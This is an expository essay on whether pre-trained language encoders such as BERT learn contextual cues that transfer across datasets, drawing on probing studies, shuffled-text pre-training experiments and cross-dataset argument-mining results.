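# Do pre-trained language encoders learn contextual cues that transfer? Separating the backbone from the parts added to it

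## What a backbone, a head and a contextual cue are

A text classifier labels a piece of text, for example as spam or not spam, positive or negative, argument or no argument. Since about 2018, the usual way to build one has been to take a large neural network that has already learned from unlabelled text, attach a small output layer, and train the result on labelled examples. The large network is nearly always a transformer, a design in which each layer updates the representation of every word using the representations of the other words. The pre-trained network is called the backbone, the output layer is the head, and the training on labelled examples is fine-tuning. Any other trained part, such as a recurrent or graph network between the backbone and the head, is an added module.

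When such a classifier scores well, it is hard to tell why. The backbone may have contained the relevant knowledge from the start, or fine-tuning may have changed it. The added parts may have learned the task from the labels. The dataset may contain a quirk that makes its labels easy to guess, or the high score may be due to chance in a single run.

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained network from Google, to pick which of two background assumptions lets a reason support a claim. The best of 20 runs reached 77%, three points below the average untrained person. The larger version of BERT had a median score of 71% and the smaller one 65%, so the choice of backbone mattered. The random start mattered too, since five of the 20 runs ended near chance even though nothing else differed between them. When Niven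 and Kao withheld the claim and the reason, this left no argument to reason about, but BERT still reached 71%. Much of its score came from single words, above all "not", which nobody could have seen from the 77% alone. In 64% of the items, only one of the two assumptions contains "not", and picking that one is right 61% of the time. When they mirrored every item by negating the claim and switching the correct answer, "not" no longer favoured either side, and the best run fell to 53%, where guessing gives 50%.

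### From masked words to a label

An encoder is a transformer that turns a text into one vector per token (a word or a piece of a word), computing each vector from the text on both sides of the token. The standard example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues trained mainly by hiding words (*BERT*, 2018). They picked 15% of the tokens at random and had the network predict each original token from the vector at its position. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged, so that the network would not depend on the marker, which never appears in fine-tuning. They also trained the network to tell whether one passage followed another in the source. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia.

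Filling in a blank often requires using context as well as knowing which words are common. To restore the missing word in "We should reduce plastic use, ___ it minimizes ocean pollution", a network has to take account of how the two halves of the sentence relate. This is why we expect pre-training to leave some contextual information in the vectors.

Newer encoders mostly still learn by predicting masked words, but they train on more text and accept longer inputs. ModernBERT, which Warner (2025) presented in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, was trained on 2 trillion tokens and takes in texts of up to 8,192 tokens. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) found that encoders did better when they learned to predict the next word first and masked words afterwards. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens and found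 that scores after fine-tuning levelled off at around 1 to 2 trillion, even though the networks kept getting better at predicting masked words.

As of 2026, encoders are smaller and less studied than decoders, which compute each token's vector only from the text before it and can therefore write text. Decoders reach the trillion-parameter scale, according to *mmBERT* (2025), while encoders typically stay below a billion. Encoders are still widely used for classification and search because they do these tasks well and need little compute. In *Seq vs Seq* (2025), Weller, Ricci and colleagues found that an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion at judging whether one sentence follows from another, even after the decoder was given extra masked-word training.

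To label a whole sentence, a classifier needs a single vector *h* in place of one per token. BERT's is the final vector of a special marker that opens every input. Averaging the token vectors is a common alternative. The head then computes

p = softmax(W*h* + b)

where W is a matrix with one row per label, b holds one number per label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. In the base version of BERT, *h* has 768 entries. With two labels, W therefore has 768 × 2 = 1,536 entries and b has 2, so the head has 1,538 parameters. (Devlin and colleagues leave out b, which saves two of them.) The backbone has about 110 million, some 70,000 times as many.

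Because the head is so small, the backbone may account for most of the model's performance, but that doesn't show that the performance comes from *pre-training*. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all 110 million parameters on the labelled data, not just the 1,538 in the head. Devlin and colleagues note that the opening marker's vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence before fine-tuning, so the information the head uses afterwards comes partly from the labelled data. Niven and Kao's head was also a single linear layer, and their model still relied on "not".

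A small head can do well even on top of an untrained network. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) combined pre-trained word vectors into sentence vectors using networks with fixed random weights, then trained only a linear classifier on the result, so the scores did not depend on a trained encoder. Over ten tasks, the best random network came on average 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. One of the random networks multiplied each word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results, so it could not register word order. On a sentiment task it scored 81.8%, against 83.5% for InferSent. InferSent is a recurrent network that predates BERT, and the gap could well be larger for a modern encoder.

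### Frozen, fully fine-tuned or adapted

The training regime determines how much the labels can change the backbone. With a frozen backbone, the pre-trained weights stay fixed and training updates only the head and any added modules. Full fine-tuning updates the backbone as well.

Devlin and colleagues compared the two on finding names of people, places and organisations in news text. The fully fine-tuned base model scored 96.4 on F1, which combines the share of names a system finds with the share of its finds that are correct. The frozen one scored 96.1. Pre-training does not account for all of that score, because the frozen system also had an added module, a two-layer recurrent network that processed BERT's vectors in both directions and was trained from scratch. When the same module got only BERT's input vectors, from before any layer had mixed in context, the system reached 91.0. The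 frozen layers therefore added about five points to what the recurrent network could achieve without them.

Added modules do not always help. When Devlin and colleagues put a recurrent network on top of a left-to-right variant of BERT and fine-tuned the whole model, its question-answering score rose from 77.8 to 84.9, but its accuracy at recognising paraphrases fell from 77.5 to 75.7. This uncertainty is the reason to compare models that have added modules with a minimal architecture, which has a backbone, the simplest head that can produce the labels, and no added module.

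Between frozen and fully fine-tuned lies a cheaper compromise. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept the pre-trained weights fixed and trained a small correction alongside them, a method known as low-rank adaptation. A weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns becomes

W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. Only A and B learn. For a matrix of 768 by 768 and r = 8, that makes 12,288 trained numbers in place of 589,824. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pre-trained network. On RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT with 125 million parameters, Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million parameters and averaged 87.2 on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. The figure for full fine-tuning, which they took from earlier work, was 86.4. The whole of that lead comes from one small task, so I would read the two as about equal.

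The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to how far a backbone has changed. Low-rank adaptation may train only 0.3 million parameters, but the product BA has as many entries as W₀ and can change every one of them. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks with each method, to equal accuracy. They then compared the singular vectors of the weight matrices, which are the directions along which a matrix acts, ranked by strength. Full fine-tuning had made small changes to the existing directions, while low-rank adaptation had added strong new ones unlike any in the pre-trained matrix. However, the models trained with low-rank adaptation had lost less of their ability to predict masked words than the fully fine-tuned ones.

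### Probes

Researchers often train a second classifier on a network's vectors to find out what they contain. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an original model f that maps a text x to a label y and computes the vectors f_l(x) at layer l. A probe is a classifier g that maps f_l(x) to some property z, and f stays frozen while g is trained. For instance, f might label reviews as positive or negative, and g might be trained to predict from f's vectors which words are nouns and which are verbs.

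A probe often has the same form as a head, a linear layer and a softmax, but only the head is part of the classifier. The head produces the classifier's answer, and in full fine-tuning its errors drive the changes in the backbone. The investigator attaches a probe afterwards as a measuring tool, and the classifier works the same with or without it. A linear head on a frozen backbone performs the same computation as a probe for the task's own labels, so in that case the two differ only in purpose.

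A probe accuracy of 87.8, Belinkov's example, is hard to interpret without a comparison, because probes also recover a fair amount of information from randomised networks. One remedy is to measure selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on arbitrary labels that it can only memorise.

### What makes a cue contextual

*Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (Feger, Boland and Dietze, 2025) gives this example of an argument: "We should reduce plastic use, because it minimizes ocean pollution." A classifier deciding whether this sentence is an argument could use the pattern *X should Y, because Z*, in which the second clause gives a reason for what the first recommends. The same pattern appears in "Students should study, because it improves grades", a sentence on an unrelated subject. The classifier could also use the word "plastic". If most sentences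 about plastic in the training data happen to be arguments, the word predicts the label there, but it will be useless on a dataset about exams.

The should-because pattern is a contextual cue, which is evidence for a label that comes from how the words in a text relate to each other, not just from which words appear. The word "plastic" is instead a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but not in the task in general.

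The words "should" and "because" are not a contextual cue by themselves. "The shop should open at nine, but we left because it was raining" contains both but makes no argument, so a classifier that only checks for the two words will get it wrong. AEC, one of the 17 datasets that Feger and colleagues examined, has this problem because its labels rest on the presence of markers such as "so", "if" and "but". The best model reached a macro F1 (the average of F1 over the two labels) of 0.96 on AEC, while models trained on the other 16 datasets scored between 0.51 and 0.57 on the same test.

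Still, patterns may transfer better than topics, because datasets have more of the relevant words in common. Feger and colleagues found that their datasets share over 73% of their function words and discourse markers, but only 7 to 36% of their overall vocabulary. The words in a should-because pattern are therefore available in nearly all datasets, unlike a topic word such as "plastic".

### Encoded, used, transferable

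Saying that an encoder "has learned" a contextual cue can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from confusing them.

Saying that a model has learned a contextual cue can mean three things. The first is that the cue is encoded, so the vectors carry the information and a probe can recover it. The second is that the cue is used, so the classifier's predictions depend on it. A probe cannot establish this, which has to be tested by removing or altering the information and seeing whether the predictions change. The third is that the cue transfers, so it enables the classifier to succeed on data from another source without further training on that source.

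A model can encode a cue without using it. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which every training example had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's vectors.

A model can also rely on a cue that does not transfer. When Feger and colleagues removed function words, discourse markers and punctuation from the sentences, scores on AEC dropped from 0.96 to between 0.51 and 0.59, so the high score had depended on what they removed. Those cues were of little use on the other datasets, where models trained on AEC scored at most 0.63. Even when transfer succeeds, it does not show which cue was responsible. If two datasets both came from debates about plastic, for example, the word "plastic" could serve as a cue in both.

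Researchers disagree about how much of a fine-tuned classifier's success comes from its backbone. One view is that pre-training supplies the contextual cues, and fine-tuning largely keeps them and links them to the labels. A second view is that fine-tuned encoders learn the dataset instead of the task, regardless of what they learned in pre-training. A third view is that the pre-trained weights contribute less than they seem to, because networks with random weights in some or all layers can come surprisingly close to the performance of pre-trained ones.

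## The view that pre-training supplies contextual cues and fine-tuning keeps them

The first argument for this view is that pre-training uses far more data than fine-tuning. BERT was pre-trained on billions of words, whereas MNLI, one of the larger labelled datasets, has 433,000 sentence pairs. An encoder that can tell a subject from an object probably learned to do so in pre-training, since the labels for most classification tasks don't identify subjects or objects.

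If the view is right, a pre-trained encoder's vectors should contain contextual information both before and after fine-tuning. Two probing studies from 2019 and 2020 tested this, and they remain the main evidence for the view.

### Edge probing

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, looked for contextual information in encoders that nobody had fine-tuned. Their method, edge probing, asks for a label for one or two spans, which are stretches of neighbouring words. The spans might be "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", for example, and the correct label marks the ice cream as the thing eaten. The method has four steps:

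1. The frozen encoder turns the sentence into one vector per token. For BERT, a weighted average of all the layers worked best, with the weights learned for each task.
2. The probe keeps only the vectors inside the spans and pools each span into a single vector.
3. A small network with one hidden layer takes the span vectors and gives each possible label a probability.
4. Training adjusts only the pooling and the small network. The score is F1 on new sentences.

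The probe doesn't receive the vectors for the rest of the sentence, so it can use information about the surrounding words only if the encoder has already included it in the span vectors.

Even so, the probe may be able to guess the answer from the words in the spans alone, since ice cream is usually the thing being eaten. Tenney and colleagues therefore trained the same probe on the encoder's embedding layer, which holds the token vectors before any layer has mixed in context. The gap between the two scores shows how much context adds. Averaged over their tasks, BERT-base scored 86.3 and its embedding layer 75.1. The gap was 15 points for dependency labelling, where the probe names the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. It was only about 2 points for one set of labels covering finer distinctions of meaning, such as whether the person doing something is aware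 of doing it.

They examined ELMo, a recurrent network that preceded BERT, more closely. Its learned weights accounted for over 70% of the gain from context, and a version with random weights above the embedding layer achieved the rest, so the architecture alone does not explain the gain. But much of the gain came from nearby words, since giving the probe the embedding vectors of two tokens on either side of each word closed 79% of the gap to the full ELMo.

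Some of the gain did not depend on how the words relate. In a task that involved labeling real-world relations such as cause and effect, adding an unordered list of the sentence's words to the embedding layer captured more than 70% of what ELMo added, because a word like "caused" often identifies the relation. An encoder can therefore score well above its embedding layer just by recording which words occur nearby, which alone is not a contextual cue.

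### BERT before and after fine-tuning

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) ran edge probes on BERT-base before and after fine-tuning it on three tasks. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SQuAD, it finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. In dependency parsing, it identifies which word each word in a sentence depends on and the grammatical relation between them.

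The table shows the probe's F1 on pre-trained BERT and the change from that score in each other condition. "Random" is a BERT with untrained weights.

| Property probed | Pre-trained | Embedding layer | Random | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 95.45 | −15.57 | −18.19 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 |
| Type of phrase | 84.35 | −24.13 | −12.88 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
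| Semantic role (who did what) | 92.87 | −13.57 | −15.04 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
| Coreference (same person or thing) | 95.72 | −5.82 | −6.15 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 |
| Real-world relation | 79.50 | −20.68 | −40.53 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

On dependency labels, BERT scores 95.45 and its embedding layer alone scores 79.88, so most labels can be predicted from the two words without context. BERT's later layers add the other 15.57 points. Random BERT also mixes the words of a sentence together, but it scores 77.26, so mixing without training doesn't produce the gain. If fine-tuning on MNLI had destroyed the contextual information, the score should have fallen towards 80. It fell by 0.51, which is 3% of the 15.57 points and less than the variation of about 0.7 between fine-tuning runs.

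Fine-tuning on SQuAD lowered scores more, by 2.49 points on dependency labels and 2.90 on semantic roles, or 16% and 21% of what context had added. Merchant and colleagues call all these effects small. They are small compared with the gap to the embedding layer, but they are three to four times the variation between runs, so fine-tuning on SQuAD does seem to lose some contextual information.

Coreference shows why scores should be compared with the embedding-layer baseline. It scores 95.72, slightly above dependency labelling, but the embedding layer alone reaches 89.90. One likely reason is that the words themselves are informative, as two mentions of "Disney" usually refer to the same company. Context adds only 5.82 points, so the 1.22 points lost after parsing are about a fifth of its contribution.

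The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers set up the test. Tenney and colleagues took their coreference examples from the same collection of texts and also probed BERT-base, but they got 74.9 for the embedding layer and 90.2 for the full model, a gap of about 15 points that is nearly three times as large. Differences in how the two teams computed F1 or chose the pairs may explain this. Whatever the cause, the 5.82-point gap is not a fixed measure of how much coreference depends on context.

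For phrase types, random BERT beats the embedding layer by 11 points. That is about half of the apparent gain from context, and it requires no pre-training, so the embedding layer alone would be a misleading baseline.

In these comparisons, the probe may have learned part of the property itself, a possibility researchers check with control tasks, and the fine-tuned classifier may not use the information the encoder contains. The properties probed are also all standard linguistic ones, and none resembles the should-because pattern. The case for the view therefore assumes that an encoder that represents subjects and objects also represents such patterns.

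### Which layers change

A probe only measures the property in its labels, so fine-tuning could change a great deal that no probe picks up. To get a broader measure, Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience. They ran the same 5,000 tokens, each in its sentence, through the pre-trained and the fine-tuned model. At a given layer, they computed the similarity of every pair of tokens within each model,

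S*ᵢⱼ* = cos(h*ᵢ*, h*ⱼ*)

where h*ᵢ* is the vector of token *i* and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This gives about 12.5 million similarities per model. The final score is the correlation between the two models' lists. It is 1 if fine-tuning has left the pattern of similarities as it was, even if all the vectors have rotated together, and it drops when tokens that used to be close move apart.

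On Wikipedia sentences, the lower layers hardly changed for any task. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the second-to-last layer still had a score of 0.84. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, the model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 of 12, but the layers above that differed sharply from it. Dependency parsing changed the model from layer 4 or 5 upwards, even though the probes had already found most dependency information there.

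Merchant and colleagues then froze the lower layers and fine-tuned the rest to test whether the changes in the upper layers were the ones that mattered. MNLI accuracy held up unless they also froze the last two layers, while SQuAD performance fell once three or fewer layers could change. Parsing performance fell with fewer layers frozen. This supports the view quite directly, since a model that does well on MNLI with ten frozen layers must be getting a lot from pre-training.

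They also removed the upper layers and fine-tuned what was left. MNLI needed only three layers for comparable accuracy, and SQuAD needed five. This makes the other results less impressive, because most of the contextual information that survives in the full model may be irrelevant to MNLI, and fine-tuning may have left it intact for that reason.

Their last experiment compared texts from different sources. Fine-tuning on MNLI changed the vectors of MNLI sentences much more than those of Wikipedia sentences, and fine-tuning on SQuAD had the same effect with its own passages. This could support the view, because the pre-trained vectors stay nearly intact for text from elsewhere. It could also mean that what the model learned from the labels mainly affects text like the training data, which would be bad for transfer. Merchant and colleagues lean towards this second reading and see room for improvement.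 The experiment can't show which reading is right, because it measured vectors rather than accuracy, and BERT was also pre-trained on Wikipedia.

Later studies have mostly also found that fine-tuning changes the upper layers most. *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) cites Mosbach and colleagues (2020) and Zhou and Srikumar (2022) for this finding. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used a related similarity measure to compare four large language models before and after fine-tuning, and found the largest changes in the later layers for every model and task.

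### Pre-training on shuffled sentences

The main objection is that pre-training may help for a much simpler reason, which is that encoders learn which words tend to occur together. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* that this mostly explains why encoders do well. To test this, they pre-trained RoBERTa-base on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence so that no word stayed in its place. A model trained this way can learn that "dog", "bites" and "man" tend to occur together, but it gets almost no evidence about who bites whom.

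They also trained a model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so it could not learn even which words tend to share a sentence. They then fine-tuned every model on normal text. Besides MNLI, the tasks included PAWS, where the model decides whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. Its designers meant it to require word order.

| Pre-training text | MNLI accuracy | PAWS accuracy |
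|---|---|---|
| Normal sentences | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Shuffled sentences | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Words drawn by frequency | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| None (random weights) | 65.7 | 56.6 |

Normal pre-training added 20.4 points on MNLI over random weights, and shuffled pre-training added 16.9, or 83% as much. On PAWS, shuffled pre-training gave 87% of the normal gain. Across tasks scored by accuracy, the shuffled model was on average 3.3 points behind the normal one, while the model trained on randomly drawn words was 18 points behind.

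The shuffled model must have learned the word order it needed for PAWS from the labelled examples. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning sentences and tested on normal ones, even the normally pre-trained model dropped from 94.5 to 72.0 on PAWS. On MNLI it fell only from 86.1 to 83.0, so MNLI depends little on word order.

The probing results also give some reason to doubt this view. A probe for dependency parsing scored 87.0 on the normal model, 79.4 on the shuffled one, and 80.1 on the one pre-trained on randomly drawn words, whose pre-training data contained no real sentences. A probe can evidently score around 80 on a model that could not have learned grammar from its pre-training.

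Sinha and colleagues also tested the models without training a probe. They masked a verb and checked whether the model gave the correct form, singular or plural, a higher probability than the wrong one. When another noun came between the subject and the verb, the normal model was right 91% of the time and the shuffled one 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. The shuffled model had learned little grammar, but this made little difference to its scores on most of the tasks.

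In the Merchant table, context adds 15.57 points to dependency labelling. That gain could come from information about how the surrounding words are arranged or about which words they are. The embedding layer has neither kind of information, so comparing against it cannot separate the two.

More recent work also suggests that much of the benefit of pre-training depends on particular words and phrases. *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni, 2025) pre-trained BERT from scratch on small collections, such as 18 million words of film reviews. Probes for the task matching each collection usually did about as well on these models as on the original BERT, which had roughly 180 times as much text. This would be surprising if BERT's advantage lay mainly in general knowledge of how words relate, because 18 million words should be too few to learn that well.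 When the original BERT was instead trained further on one of the collections, the gain or loss on a task correlated at 0.74 with how many of the task's short word sequences also appeared in that collection.

### What a defender can answer

A defender of this view can argue that the experiment shows how well a model can do without learning word order in pre-training, but not what a normal model does once it has learned it. If fine-tuning can teach the missing word order from labels, the shuffled model may reach a similar score in a different way. The differences also look larger when counted as errors, since the shuffled model made about 25% more errors on MNLI and nearly twice as many on PAWS.

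The shuffled text also kept some word order. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, point out that the text was shuffled before the tokenizer split rare words into pieces. The pieces of a word therefore stayed in order, and the model could learn from them what it means for one token to follow another. In short sentences, some neighbouring words also stayed together by chance. Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple probe to tell which of two words comes first in a normal sentence. With 2,000 training examples, the probe was right 82% of the time on the normal model, 66% on the model trained on shuffled text and 50% on a model without position information.

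Their other reply concerns the choice of tasks. They fine-tuned the same models on harder tests, and on six that depend more on context, the shuffled model trailed the normal one by 8.1 points on average. One of the six, WinoGrande, tests what a pronoun or a blank refers to in sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Both names fit the topic equally well, so a model has to work out who did the explaining. The normal model scored 62.9% and the shuffled one 55.7%. Guessing gives 50%, so the shuffled model lost more than half of the normal model's advantage over chance. WinoGrande was filtered to remove examples that a model could solve from word associations. On ReCoRD, another filtered test, the shuffled model scored 12 points lower than the normal one.

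This seems to me the best answer available, but it supports only a narrower version of the view. Pre-training does supply knowledge about how words relate, and fine-tuning can't always replace it. On ordinary benchmarks such as MNLI, though, most of the gain from pre-training doesn't require that knowledge, so a good score there is weak evidence that a classifier has it.

### What newer probing studies add

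In 2019, several researchers described BERT as a traditional language-processing pipeline, with grammar in the lower layers and meaning in the higher ones. Recent studies support a looser version of this description. *Derivational Probing* (2025) found that BERT's lower layers build small phrases such as "the brilliant architect", and that the structure linking the main verb to its subject and object appears in higher layers.

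There is less evidence on newer encoders. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) probed grammar at many points inside six models. The best point listed is the 16th of 26 for BERT-base, the 30th of 46 for ModernBERT and the 9th of 13 for DeBERTa-v3, another recent encoder. All three are around two-thirds of the way up, so the newer designs resemble BERT in this respect. But the best point for a RoBERTa trained on shuffled text is also the 9th of 13, so the location of the best point doesn't show that a model learned grammar from normal sentences.

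Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, including BERT and DeBERTa-v3. In English, their probes identified inflection, such as past tense or plural, with an accuracy of about 0.9 or more at every layer. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6, so the probes were not just memorising. Word identity became harder to recover in higher layers, most of all in the encoders. This fits the idea that upper layers replace information about word identity with information about context, but the support is only indirect because the ending of a word like "jumped" often reveals its inflection without any context.

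Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, used no trained probes. They looked for "magnets", tokens whose direction predicts the length of other tokens' vectors. In the early layers of BERT and four decoders, function words such as "the" tended to be magnets associated with short vectors in tokens pointing the same way. Deleting these early magnets from a fine-tuned BERT, by setting their vectors to zero, cut its accuracy at identifying parts of speech from 91% to below 10% but spared tasks about meaning. Deleting strong late-layer magnets of the opposite kind, associated with long vectors, had the reverse effect. This is stronger evidence for a division between layers than a probe can give. But zeroing a vector removes everything it contains, so the damage can't be attributed to lost grammar alone.

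The broadest check is *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 papers on grammar in transformers. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered grammatical information, usually most successfully from the middle layers. Publication bias may explain some of that agreement, and BERT and its variants account for 58% of all the results in the review. The probes succeeded about equally often for every kind of grammar, but the models' behaviour varied much more, with better results on subject-verb agreement than on phenomena that involve meaning, such as negation.

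## The view that fine-tuned encoders learn the dataset instead of the task

Fine-tuning rewards a classifier for predicting the labels in one dataset, whatever cues it uses. A shortcut such as the word "plastic" can therefore reduce the training error just as the should-because pattern does. The test sentences usually come from the same collection and contain the same shortcut, so we can't tell from the test score which of the two the classifier learned.

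Researchers can check this view by testing a classifier on another dataset for the same task. Argument mining, the task of finding arguments in text, suits this test because many research groups have built datasets for it. Feger and colleagues ran the largest such comparison and subtitled their paper "State-Of-The-Art Models Learn Datasets, Not Arguments".

### Seventeen datasets for one task

They reviewed 52 datasets from 2008 to 2024 and kept 17 that were reproducible, large enough, and labeled single sentences or tweets as argument or no argument. The texts include medical abstracts, Wikipedia articles, persuasive essays, US presidential debates and company earnings calls. From each dataset they drew 850 arguments and 850 non-arguments. They used 1,020 of these for training, 340 for choosing the training settings and 340 for testing. With equal numbers of both labels, random guessing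 gives a macro F1 of about 0.5, and a classifier that always predicts the same label gets 0.33.

Feger and colleagues compared four encoders. BERT and RoBERTa are standard, and DistilBERT is a smaller network trained to imitate BERT. The fourth, WRAP, had an extra stage of pre-training meant to help it recognise arguments on any topic. They fine-tuned each encoder on one dataset at a time and tested it on all 17, which gives 17 × 17 = 289 scores per encoder. In 17 of these, the training and test sentences come from the same dataset, and the other 272 measure transfer. They ran everything three times with different samples and random starts.

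### Scores at home and elsewhere

When training and test sentences came from the same dataset, the best encoder for each dataset averaged 0.79. Feger and colleagues also report the best of the four encoders' scores for each transfer from one dataset to another, yet 97% of these scores are below 0.79, about 62% are below 0.65, and 8% are below 0.5. Averaged over the whole matrix of dataset pairs, WRAP scored 0.61, BERT 0.58, RoBERTa 0.57 and DistilBERT 0.56.

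The 3% that reached the home average are eight pairs of datasets. Seven are tests of WRAP on TACO, a collection of tweets that Feger and Dietze (2024) presented in *TACO*. They also built WRAP. The eighth is BERT trained on SCIARK and tested on ABSTRCT, with a score of 0.82. Both datasets contain scientific abstracts, and SCIARK's makers had transfer to ABSTRCT in mind. So the three standard encoders matched the home average on new data only once, on a dataset that closely resembled the training data.

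The table shows seven of the 17 test datasets. Each number is the best macro F1 among the four encoders.

| Test dataset | Text | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the best single other dataset | Trained on all 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABSTRCT | Medical abstracts | 0.89 | 0.82 (SCIARK) | 0.74 |
| ARGUMINSCI | Computer graphics papers | 0.84 | 0.77 (ABSTRCT) | 0.59 |
| UKP | Mixed sources | 0.79 | 0.74 (IAM) | 0.70 |
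| PE | Persuasive essays | 0.78 | 0.71 (SCIARK) | 0.69 |
| FINARG | Earnings calls | 0.68 | 0.68 (USELEC) | 0.66 |
| AEC | Online debates | 0.96 | 0.63 (PE) | 0.57 |
| TACO | Tweets | 0.88 | 0.85 (VACC) | 0.76 |

AEC, whose labels depend on a few markers, provides the clearest example of classifiers learning the dataset instead of the task. Encoders trained on it scored at most 0.56 on any other dataset.

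The results on FINARG, a dataset of earnings calls, show why 0.79 is a harsh standard for the rest. An encoder trained on presidential debates (USELEC) does as well on FINARG as one trained on FINARG itself. On CMV and WTP, the best outside training data gives a score within 0.01 of the home score. The home scores on these two datasets are only 0.67 and 0.65, so their labels seem hard to predict from single sentences whatever the training data, and a transfer score of 0.66 is hardly a failure to generalise.

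The lowest scores are also ambiguous. An encoder trained on AEC got 0.36 on SCIARK, and one trained on AFS, another debate dataset, got 0.37 on FINARG. Both are close to the 0.33 of a classifier that always gives the same answer. A classifier can score this low because it has learned nothing useful, or because it ranks the sentences sensibly but has the threshold between the labels in the wrong place. Macro F1 doesn't distinguish these cases. Feger and colleagues found that the encoders missed about 44% of the arguments and wrongly flagged about 26% of the other sentences, so at least part of the problem is that the threshold for labelling a sentence an argument is too high.

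### When datasets disagree about what an argument is

A classifier could learn its task perfectly and still fail on another dataset that defines the task differently. Eleven of the 17 datasets count a sentence as an argument if it contains a claim, but some define a claim as a stance on an issue and others as a conclusion. ACQUA collects comparisons of products and technologies, such as a sentence explaining why someone chose one database system over another. TACO requires an inference. Feger and colleagues acknowledge that these differences lower the transfer scores, but their matrix can't show by how much, because both the text and the definition change between datasets.

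A follow-up comes closer to separating them. Feger, Boland and Dietze helped organise *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026* (2026), part of Touché, a series of public competitions on argument analysis. Teams got training data from ten of the datasets, including PE and USELEC but not TACO. The organisers then labelled 340 texts from TACO three times, once each under the guidelines of TACO, PE and USELEC. A system trained on PE can therefore be tested on new text labelled under PE's definition.

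One team entered a fine-tuned RoBERTa that also used summaries of the guidelines. It scored 0.77 on PE's own essays and 0.67 on tweets labelled by PE's guidelines. The corresponding scores for USELEC were 0.76 and 0.67. On the same tweets labelled by TACO's definition, which was new to the system, it scored 0.60. The change of text lowered the score by about 0.09, and the change of definition lowered it by another 0.07.

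These figures come from one system and 340 tweets, and the definitions changed slightly because the organisers had to adapt the essay and debate guidelines to Twitter. Another team's fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a decoder, showed the same pattern with larger losses. Its score fell from 0.79 on essays to 0.62 on tweets under PE's guidelines, and to 0.51 with TACO's labels. Differing definitions can explain much of the poor transfer in the matrix, but these classifiers also lost at least a third of their advantage over guessing when the definition stayed nominally the same.

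Some labels may also be impossible for any classifier to predict from a single sentence. Feger (2025) concedes in his thesis, *The Limits of Progress*, that people use the surrounding sentences and the annotation guidelines to recognise an argument, while the encoders in the matrix received only isolated sentences.

### Removing half the words

Poor transfer shows that a classifier learned something specific to its dataset, but not what. Feger and colleagues suspected it was topic words. Within the datasets, arguments and other sentences are nearly identical in features such as length and the mix of word types, while their content words overlap by only 19% on average. That overlap would be fairly low even between two random halves of a dataset, since most words are rare, but a classifier could still use the differing words as a shortcut.

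To test this, they removed function words, discourse markers and punctuation, which cut about half the words from each sentence. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". This removes the should-because pattern. Scores should fall if the encoders relied on such patterns and stay the same if they relied on topics.

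| Encoder | One training dataset: full text | One training dataset: content words | 16 training datasets: full text | 16 training datasets: content words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

When trained on one dataset, the three standard encoders lost at most 0.02. WRAP lost 0.05, the only statistically significant drop. Feger and colleagues conclude that the standard encoders' performance does not come from learning how arguments are built.

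How far this conclusion holds depends on whether they retrained the encoders on the shortened sentences or only tested the existing classifiers on them. They don't say which in their paper. Feger writes in the thesis that they repeated the experiments with only content words kept, which suggests retraining. If so, the result shows that content words are sufficient for these scores, but not that the original classifiers relied on them. A classifier trained on full sentences might use "because" and still get the same score as one trained on shortened sentences, which might use "plastic" since nothing better is left. Testing the original classifiers on shortened sentences would be more direct, although that kind of text would be new to them.

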